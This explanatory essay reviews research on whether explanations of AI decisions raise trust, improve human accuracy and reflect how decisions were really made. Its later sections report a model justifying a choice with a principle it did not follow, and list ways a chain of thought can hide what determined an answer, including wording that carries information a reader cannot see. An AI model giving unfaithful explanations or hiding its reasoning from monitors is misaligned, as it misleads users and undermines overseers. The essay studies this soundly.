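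The Dublin researchers think that explanations increased trust by making the process seem fair. Psychologists and legal scholars call this procedural justice, which is separate from whether the outcome is right. The philosopher Morin-Martel divides it into respect, trustworthiness, neutrality and voice (the chance to put one's side of the case), and notes that people accept rulings against them more readily when they feel fairly treated. In the Dublin experiment, respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. On this account, an explanation shows the losing party that the court thinks she is owed one, and it could do so even if she didn't follow the technical details.

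That percentage is based on how people's ratings correlated. The researchers varied the explanation but did not separately vary how respectful the court seemed, so people who felt better about the whole process might have rated both respect and trust higher. A more direct test would give some participants a considerate letter with no information about the AI. If their trust rose almost as much as it did with an explanation, respect would be a good explanation of the result.

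In earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one. Giving the parties a hearing or making the AI's decision interpretable narrowed the gap. But the gap had more to do with people's beliefs about how accurate and thorough each judge was than with having a voice. An explanation might therefore also raise trust partly by making the AI seem more competent. In the Dublin experiment, cognitive trust rose more than affective trust, which fits this reading but doesn't rule out the other.

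### Fewer appeals

The fall in intended appeals is a good result only if the rulings are sound. Suppose 100 people lose AI-assisted cases and ten of the rulings are wrong. An explanation that discouraged appeals equally across all 100 would save the courts the time and expense of some hopeless cases, but it would also leave some of those ten people without a remedy. Ideally, an explanation would make people less likely to appeal against a sound ruling and more likely to appeal against a bad one. The press release on the Dublin results doesn't compare sound and unsound rulings, so it doesn't show whether the explanations did this.

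AI rulings might not always be sound. The Irish Times, in *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), reports an experiment by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who had two AI models argue opposite sides of real appeal cases while a third acted as judge. They varied which model argued which side to see how much the quality of the advocacy affected the verdict. Across 20 configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and in the most extreme pairings it won more than 90%. Some effect of this kind is healthy, because a judge should be open to good arguments, but at 90% the result seems to depend more on the advocate than on the case. The experiment had no human judge, so it may exaggerate the problem for courts where AI only assists.

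Someone who lost to a better advocate would have good reason to appeal. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in court* (2026), Ljubiša Metikoš, who wrote his dissertation on the subject, argues that courts must be able to explain their AI systems so that citizens can contest decisions. He also says that leaving a system as a black box shows a profound lack of respect. The Dublin researchers connect explanation with respect too, but Metikoš wants people to use explanations to challenge rulings, while the Dublin participants became less inclined to appeal.

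The content of an explanation may affect whether it increases trust. Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that current explanations mostly describe how a system works, when decision subjects also need justifications. In the loan example, "two missed payments raised your estimated risk" is a description. A justification would say why the bank thinks it fair to hold two missed payments against someone who has otherwise paid on time. Given only the description, an applicant can check it for mistakes but can't challenge the bank's reasons for thinking the decision fair.

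### When more explanation lowers acceptance

Delivery riders are also decision subjects, and they can learn from an explanation because the same decision may come up again next week. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reports an experiment in which researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia studied how 1,107 riders reacted to a fine imposed by an AI system. The explanation could be factual or counterfactual, and it could refer to the rider's own delivery or to a general rule:

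| | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|
| **Factual** | The delivery was three minutes late, so the rules required a fine |
| **Counterfactual** | You would have avoided the fine if you had taken only orders you could finish on time |
| **Personal** | Your delivery was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late |
| **General** | Late deliveries normally lead to a fine |

Riders accepted the fine more readily when the explanation was either counterfactual or personal, but they resisted the decision when it was both. The researchers attributed this to cognitive overload, since riders had to think through an alternative course of events while also taking in detailed data about themselves.

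Overload is less plausible here than it would be for long explanations, because the examples are only a sentence each. The combination might also have felt like a reprimand. A rider who reads that he was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late, and that he should have turned down the order, may conclude that the platform is timing him to the second and blaming him for accepting its work. Riders in the experiment found the combined explanation confusing, but they also saw it as unnecessary interference, which fits a reprimand better than overload. In either case, two explanations that work separately may not work together. The experiment measured acceptance of a decision, which is close to trust but not the same, because a rider may accept a fine he thinks is unfair if he can't afford to fight it.

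People who hand over a task have a different reason to dislike explanations. Roy, Nazari Tehrani and Rasoolimanesh surveyed 421 Australian travellers about using generative AI to plan trips. Travellers were more willing to delegate if they thought the AI was reliable and its provider would be accountable for mistakes. But those who saw the AI as more transparent were less willing to delegate at every level, from letting it draft an itinerary to letting it make the final decision. Roy and colleagues call this a transparency paradox. They think people use AI to avoid comparing flights and hotels, and that a long account of how it compared them makes them do some of that work again.

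This was a survey, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Travellers who like to plan their own trips may notice more transparency because they read the AI's sources closely, but they may never have intended to delegate much. Transparency could also have given travellers good reason to delegate less, by making clear the risks of relying on AI. Roy and colleagues mention official Australian warnings that AI can give outdated timetables, get visa rules wrong and recommend hotels that have closed.

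Roy and colleagues recommend "progressive disclosure", in which the system gives the essentials first and shows its evidence and reasoning to anyone who asks. This would save time for travellers who don't want the detail, but an explanation can then affect only the people who choose to open it.

### Choosing not to look

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender to test whether they would choose to see an explanation of an AI's prediction. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of requests from unemployed borrowers for real $10,000 loans. An AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation on which loan to fund or override it and approve both.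 Before deciding, they could ask to see the prediction, and in many versions of the experiment they could also ask for an explanation of it.

According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, some participants got a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the others got $1.00 if the loan was repaid, so that, like the lender, they gained from repayment.

In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, around 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk scores for borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Paying participants when borrowers repaid made them more likely to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. Altiorem reports that avoidance of the explanation rose by 8.8 percentage points. The difference almost disappeared when the researcher, Chan, replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary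 ones. Participants seem to have suspected that the explanation would show the AI marking down borrowers for their race or gender, which would have made it uncomfortable to follow a recommendation that paid them. A wish to save reading would not explain why the demographic details mattered.

They were right to expect discomfort. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Altiorem adds that this shift did not come from participants changing their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Apparently, they could lose trust in the AI's fairness while still trusting it to predict repayment.

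Chan also found that people undervalue explanations when fairness is not at stake. In a second experiment, an AI labelled a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the label, the AI had probably overestimated the risk. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. Many seem to have treated the news as a substitute for the explanation, although they needed both to judge the label.

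A real loan officer has more at stake than a dollar, including their career and possibly scrutiny from a regulator, so the effects may differ in size at a bank. But the incentive is realistic, because lenders care about repayment and may reward staff for it. In Harvard Business Review, Chan concludes that when people have an incentive to remain ignorant, employers should not let them decide entirely for themselves whether to use explanations. He suggests training staff and giving them incentives to review the explanations and document what they found.

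### Evidence from clinicians

Clinicians have years of professional training, unlike most participants in the experiments above. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, explanations could increase or decrease trust, depending on factors such as their complexity and coherence.

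This count gives every study the same weight, although one included 295 physicians and another only two. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate or worse in all ten. Some of the positive results are also weaker than they look. In the study of 295 physicians, at three hospitals in Taiwan, those who saw the AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but their trust may have made the results seem more explainable. In another study, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but people can misjudge what has changed their minds.

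A larger study of x-rays found little or no effect on trust. Gaube and colleagues showed x-rays, with and without explanatory annotations, to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The annotations did not make either group noticeably more confident in their diagnoses, but the non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them.

Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists who work with cancer drugs to study how clinicians use explanations, and found two common problems. Some skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, thought them redundant or did not want to delay the decision. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. Explanations could raise this second group's trust without giving them any new reason to trust the system. In a later study by the same team, 41 practitioners understood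 counterfactuals and explanations by example more easily than the other types, but did not see the AI as more technically competent because of them.

### What raises, lowers or fails to change trust

Explanations seem most likely to raise trust when people would otherwise get none and care how the institution treats them, as in the court experiment. Even a short explanation might raise the trust of a loan applicant who would otherwise get a bare rejection letter. An officer who has used the model for years already has his own view of it, and another chart may not change his mind even if he reads it.

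Trust can also depend on something an explanation of the model does not address. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which researchers and local people created a digital tool that showed individuals their carbon footprint. Participants appreciated detailed information about the data, the calculations and their limitations, but it had little effect on their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit. An applicant may similarly want to know whether the bank is using the model to treat people consistently or to find those it can charge more, which she cannot learn from a list of the factors in her score.

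Trust is most likely to fall when an explanation reveals something the reader objects to. Acceptance or willingness to delegate can also fall when an explanation takes more effort than the reader wanted to make, or feels intrusive, although the studies of riders and travellers didn't measure trust itself. A bank should fix its model if the explanations reveal that it penalises women, but shorten the explanations if officers ignore them because they run to three pages.

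Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Either could raise trust scores. To tell them apart, a bank could show officers the same kind of explanation for a good model and a bad one, and check whether they trust the good model more. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten clinical studies tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

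## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers has to compare how many cases the officers get right with and without explanations. Reviews that pool experiments of this kind have consistently found that explanations improve accuracy very little on average. The individual experiments suggest this may be partly because people often treat an explanation as a reason to accept the advice, whether or not the advice is right.

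### What explanations add to accuracy

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. The comparison with no help covered about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with advice alone covered about 7,700.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
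| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions, against advice alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples, against advice alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, against advice alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose loan officers working alone get 62% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them score between 52% and 72%. A difference of 0.52 would raise the average to about 67%, a higher score than roughly 70% of the unaided officers get. With the same spread, a difference of 0.09 between officers who get explanations and officers who get only the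 advice would be 0.9 percentage points, or about one more right decision per hundred cases.

Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias by looking for flaws such as unclear assignment of participants to groups or selective reporting. The average difference was 0.05 in the 17 studies at low risk and 0.28 in the four at high risk. Without those four, the estimate falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

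Haag found no reliable difference between the three types of explanation (p = 0.49). Feature attributions are the only type whose interval excludes zero, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are much wider and overlap with it almost completely. Haag suggests that what matters is whether an explanation fits the task. For instance, an officer who has to sort forty files into approvals and refusals may have little use for a counterfactual about an applicant's salary.

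Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had reached a similar result from nine articles. They estimated that explanations improved on advice alone by 0.07, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.30, which was not a significant effect. The two reviews' estimates are close even though Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score, such as "84% sure", as an explanation, while Haag allowed it in the group that got advice alone.

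A small average effect on accuracy could mean that explanations do almost nothing, or that they help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong. In the hundred loan cases described earlier, explanation B raised the officer's accuracy even though he almost stopped rejecting bad advice. Neither review can distinguish between the two possibilities, because both pool overall accuracy.

### People and AI together

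It is also not enough for people to do better with an AI's help than without it, since a bank could let the model decide by itself. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

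The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice about it. If so, it is hardest for explanations to help where banks most want to use a model, which is where it outperforms their staff.

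In a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, almost all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). But explanations could produce such gains just by making people follow a stronger AI more often, so the finding doesn't show that people got better at spotting mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

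### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was more accurate than the people it advised in all the earlier experiments that had credited explanations with improving decisions. In one experiment on deceptive reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI 87% and people with its help 75%. Anything that made those people follow the AI more often would probably have raised their score, even an uninformative explanation.

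They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. For other groups, the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer or, for the logic questions, gave a short argument. For the reviews, participants earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by always following an AI that was right 84% of the time.

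On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they reached 89%, which was higher than either people or the AI scored alone. When the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted, they scored 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. When Bansal and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI was right, they found that explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and logic questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, and participants may have learned from them to rely on it less.

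People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, in which case its content would hardly matter. But the explanations in this experiment were also one-sided. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, highlighting the praise may lead a reader to stop before the complaint. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so a wrong recommendation came with a plausible argument.

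A group given meaningless explanations would have helped to separate these interpretations, but the experiment didn't include one. In a pilot study, highlighting words on both sides reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice, which would be surprising if any explanation were enough to impress people. But in the main study, two-sided highlighting made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

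The poor quality of the explanations doesn't seem to account for the results either. For the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights that one of the researchers had selected by hand, and these did not significantly improve on the AI's highlights.

### The cost of checking

People may also accept a wrong recommendation because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation makes a difference only if it changes that balance.

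A simple version for the loan officer, with invented numbers, would be:

*expected saving = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake*

Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases, a check would catch half of its mistakes, and each mistake a reviewer misses takes him an hour to deal with later. Checking then saves him an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes per file. If checking means rereading the whole file for 15 minutes, he is better off accepting the recommendation. If an explanation points him to one payment record that he can look up in three minutes, he should check. Accurate models may pose a problem, however, because if the model were wrong in only 2% of cases, checking would save an average of 36 seconds, and even the three-minute check would not be worth his time.

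Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why so many experiments found no benefit. In a reading test, for instance, following the AI's written explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question from the passage. They tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where working alone took much more effort, people followed wrong advice less often when it came with an explanation. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand and when a right answer paid more. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand or the maze was hard.

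This is stronger causal evidence than the pooled reviews provide, because the researchers varied both the effort and the reward. But the account works best when people can judge how useful an explanation would be to them. Chan's participants offered to pay less for an explanation of a borrower's risk label just when new information had made the explanation more useful. An officer might likewise skip a three-minute check because he underestimates what he would learn from it.

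### Making people think first

Designers can also add a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think about a case before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that such features reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation.

People did not like the forcing functions. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants in that experiment performed best with the designs they trusted and preferred least, and they also rejected more right advice. If a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, an officer has four times as many chances to reject right advice as wrong advice, so a forcing function that made him slightly more sceptical of all advice could easily lower his accuracy.

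The benefit was also uneven. *To Trust or to Think* reports that it was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort and are presumably the most likely to check without prompting. An officer who wants to finish his cases quickly can wait out a thirty-second delay without looking at the file.

### Explanations that a reader can verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An accurate description of the AI's reasoning isn't enough if the person still can't tell whether the answer is right.

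Mazes fit this idea well because anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze, and if it crosses a wall, the answer is wrong. Highlighted words in a beer review can't be checked this way, because a reader needs the rest of the review to know what the reviewer thought overall. A reader can in principle verify an argument about a logic question, but that may take as much work as solving the question.

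Fok and Weld think that in most decision tasks, no explanation makes a model's advice easy to verify. In lending, for example, an explanation can't show a loan officer that the model is right about whether an applicant will default, because the outcome is in the future. The officer can verify only some of what the prediction depends on, such as whether the applicant was at fault for missed payments.

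An explanation is more useful when the reader can check it against specific records, as with "missed payments on 3 March and 3 April" but not "recent payment difficulties suggest caution."

### Explanations by language models

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether factual claims were true. People who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as people who read search results, and faster. But they tended to believe the explanation even when it was wrong. The experiment used a model from 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to recognise.

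Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which features of an answer affect how much people rely on it. In their experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had in the beer reviews. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Designers can add sources, but contradictions help only because they are visible signs of a mistake, and a more fluent model might stop contradicting itself while still getting the answer wrong.

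Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly said nitrogen, and one AI agreed with 87% confidence. The other used the right method but made an arithmetic error, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. A player who relied on the confidence scores would have chosen carbon, but anyone who checked the arithmetic in the explanation could see the mistake.

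The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, compared with the 78% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the relevant cases, and failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.9%. Quiz players may be unusually good at judging advice because they often recognise a right answer once they hear it. Gor and colleagues had also chosen questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses.

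Their paper says that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers "12% more often", and elsewhere that such explanations raised appropriate switching by 12%. This figure covers only cases where a team started with a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure overall accuracy or show whether the same explanations also led teams to abandon right answers. The paper gives no starting rate or statistical test for the figure, and doesn't say whether it means 12 percentage points or a 12% relative increase. If teams normally abandoned half of their wrong answers, the new rate would be 62% under the first reading and 56% under the second.

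It is also unclear whether citing clues caused the change. Gor and colleagues observed whatever explanations the AIs wrote, and those that cited evidence more often came with right answers, so teams may have switched because they recognised the answer. To test the effect of the clues, researchers would need to show some teams an answer with clues and other teams the same answer without them. Evidence from the question was one of the few features linked both to right answers and to the explanations players chose, which supports the idea that clues are worth attending to. Players were also drawn to quotation marks and to words repeated from the question, which were poor guides to whether an answer was right.

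Agreement with an AI misled the teams more seriously. When a team's wrong answer matched one AI's answer and the other AI had the right one, the team stuck with its mistake in 64.5% of 31 cases. The sample is small, but the difference from the usual 3.9% is too large to put down to chance. A bank that adds a second model to check the first could have the same problem if the officer treats one model's agreement with him as confirmation.

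### Better explanations, confidence scores or evidence

Some researchers conclude that explanations need to improve. The maze experiments, in which easier explanations reduced over-reliance, support this view, and so do the results for sources in Kim's experiment. Haag's comparison gives little reason to expect much from switching between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Better explanations would have to make mistakes easier to find, which may require redesigning the task as well.

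A confidence score is simpler than an explanation and takes a second to read. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw a recommendation with a score beat both the AI and people working alone on all three tasks, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. The score may not explain all of the improvement, because no group saw the recommendation without it. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of confidence scores.

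A confidence score can only help if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues calibrated the scores for their review tasks before showing them to anyone. In the quiz tournaments, each AI produced confidence on its own scale, and when the AIs and the players disagreed, choosing by confidence was little better than chance. A loan officer with a well-calibrated score would still know only which files to examine more closely, not what to look for in them.

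Tim Miller proposed a bigger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In what he calls evaluative AI, the system makes no recommendation. The reviewer considers the possible decisions, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. For the refused applicant, the officer's screen might list two missed payments and a modest income as evidence for refusal, and three years at the same address as evidence against it. Miller argues that recommendations take control away from people and don't match how they usually reason, which is by forming hypotheses and testing them.

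The closest evidence suggests that showing people both sides reduces over-reliance but may not make them more accurate. Si and colleagues had the language model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. People then over-relied on the model less, but did no better than people with search results. Bansal and colleagues tried an "adaptive" display that showed evidence for the alternative only when the AI was unsure. In those cases people were less inclined to agree with the AI, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. People may have doubted the recommendation without being able to work out the right answer themselves. Neither of Bansal's two-sided displays fully tests Miller's proposal, because both still included a recommendation.

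Evaluative AI would also give the officer more work. If he now accepts recommendations because he has forty files to clear, he may instead skim the evidence and refuse anyone with a missed payment. The bank would find this harder to detect because, without recommendations to follow or reject, it could not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, only the quality of the final decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest putting less effort into explanations and confidence scores and more into dividing the work between the person and the AI. In most of the experiments they reviewed in 2024, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether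 dividing the work helps. In the 2026 follow-up, experiments with some division of labour did better than the rest, though this was another exploratory result. At the bank, the model could estimate the risk from the recorded data while the officer checks whether the records are right.

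## Whether an explanation shows how the decision was really made

Researchers can measure whether explanations improve decisions without knowing whether the explanations are faithful, and an explanation that sounds right may not show how the decision was really made. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

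A principle of inaction can't account for both choices. But someone who saw only the first would have had no reason to doubt the explanation, because the principle is respectable and the choice fits it. Any single decision fits many explanations. The refusal of the loan applicant fits a model that penalises missed payments, one that penalises low incomes and one that penalises her postcode. Those models would treat other applicants differently, but the loan officer has only her file. He can judge whether missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but he can't tell whether they were why the model refused hers.

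To find out how a model reached its output, someone has to change the input and see whether the output changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer code. Google's Gemma 3 had to describe a function that returns random numbers, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Blaming careless arithmetic would have sounded just as reasonable as blaming the names, but nobody would have predicted from it that renaming the inputs would prevent the mistake.

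Karvonen and colleagues built an AI agent that runs 5 to 15 experiments of this kind on each odd behaviour and then writes an explanation. Even with that evidence, they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI predict the effect of changing a prompt. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than when it simply read the conversation.

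### How SHAP divides the credit

Some methods of feature attribution change the inputs systematically. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the best known. To see how it works, suppose the bank's model used only income and missed payments, and gave these estimates of the risk of default:

| | No missed payments | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Income of £45,000** | 4% | 10% |
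| **Income of £30,000** | 8% | 24% |

The applicant earns £30,000 and has missed two payments, so her estimate is 24%. SHAP needs something to compare her with. Here it is an applicant who earns £45,000 and has missed no payments, with an estimate of 4%. The method divides the gap of 20 percentage points between the two inputs:

1. Start from the comparison applicant and change the income first. The estimate rises from 4% to 8%, so income gets 4 points. Then add the missed payments. The estimate rises from 8% to 24%, so they get 16 points.
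2. Start again and add the missed payments first. The estimate rises from 4% to 10%, so they get 6 points. Then change the income. The estimate rises from 10% to 24%, so income gets 14 points.
3. Average the two orders. Income gets (4 + 14) / 2 = 9 points and missed payments get (6 + 16) / 2 = 11 points.

The parts add up to the applicant's estimate (4 + 9 + 11 = 24). The averaging is necessary because the order affects the result and there is no reason to prefer any one order. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million possible orders, so software often estimates the average instead of calculating it in full.

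The officer can conclude that missed payments account for slightly more of the gap than income does, but not how much a higher salary would lower the applicant's risk. A salary of £45,000 would lower it by 14 points, to 10%, which is below the bank's 15% cut-off, although SHAP attributes only 9 points to income. The figures differ because low income and missed payments add more risk together than the sum of their separate effects. Income alone adds 4 points and missed payments alone add 6. The other 10 points appear only when both are present, and SHAP splits them equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it isn't part of the model. The figures also don't show whether 24% is a good estimate of her risk.

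### Why attributions can disagree

The result depends on the comparison group. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with a group in which everyone earns £45,000 and half have missed two payments. The group's average estimate is 7%, which leaves 17 points to divide. The same calculation now attributes 11.5 points to income and 5.5 to missed payments. Income has become the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

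Another method might measure how far the estimate falls when one input is changed to the first comparison applicant's value. This gives 14 points for income and 16 for missed payments, a total of 30, which is more than the whole gap. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things. An officer who sees only one set cannot know that a different choice would have put another reason first. A bank that did not want to draw attention to an input could look for a comparison that made it seem unimportant.

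Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", because they show how outputs vary with inputs, not how the model computes them. In the loan example, every figure comes from the model itself rather than an imitation of it, but nobody could infer from 9 and 11 that a higher income alone would have been enough. With a model this small, the bank could show the applicant the table instead.

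### Readable models and their critics

Rudin also gives reasons for using readable models that don't depend on the faults of explanations. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain a mistake. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate as COMPAS. With a readable model, a judge could also see which facts are left out. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

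One reply is that opaque models are usually more accurate, a view Babic and colleagues take in a 2021 article quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Rudin denies this for structured data such as loan files. She cites her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. This is one researcher's experience, but a bank can easily train both kinds of model on its own records to see whether using the readable one would reduce accuracy.

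Babic and colleagues nevertheless agree with Rudin about added explanations. They write that these explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. So the critics disagree mainly about whether readable models are good enough to replace opaque ones. Rudin also concedes that a company that charges for each prediction may lose its business if customers can read the model and do the calculation themselves.

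Medicine is a harder case because much of the data consists of images. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decision concerns an individual patient. A common method, the heat map, marks the parts of an image that most affected the result. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A map of a chest x-ray might likewise mark the correct part of the lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the model responded to signs of it.

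The same maps can be more useful across many patients. If they repeatedly highlight a hospital's label in the corner of the x-ray, developers have found a fault to investigate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explainable AI against critics who doubt its reliability and worry about its place in medical guidelines and standards. Using explanations for auditing is easier to defend than using them for individual patients, because an auditor can investigate a suspicious pattern before acting on it, while a doctor has to decide about the patient in front of her.

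### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may omit whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then produce reasons for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't describe that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that a human reader can't see.

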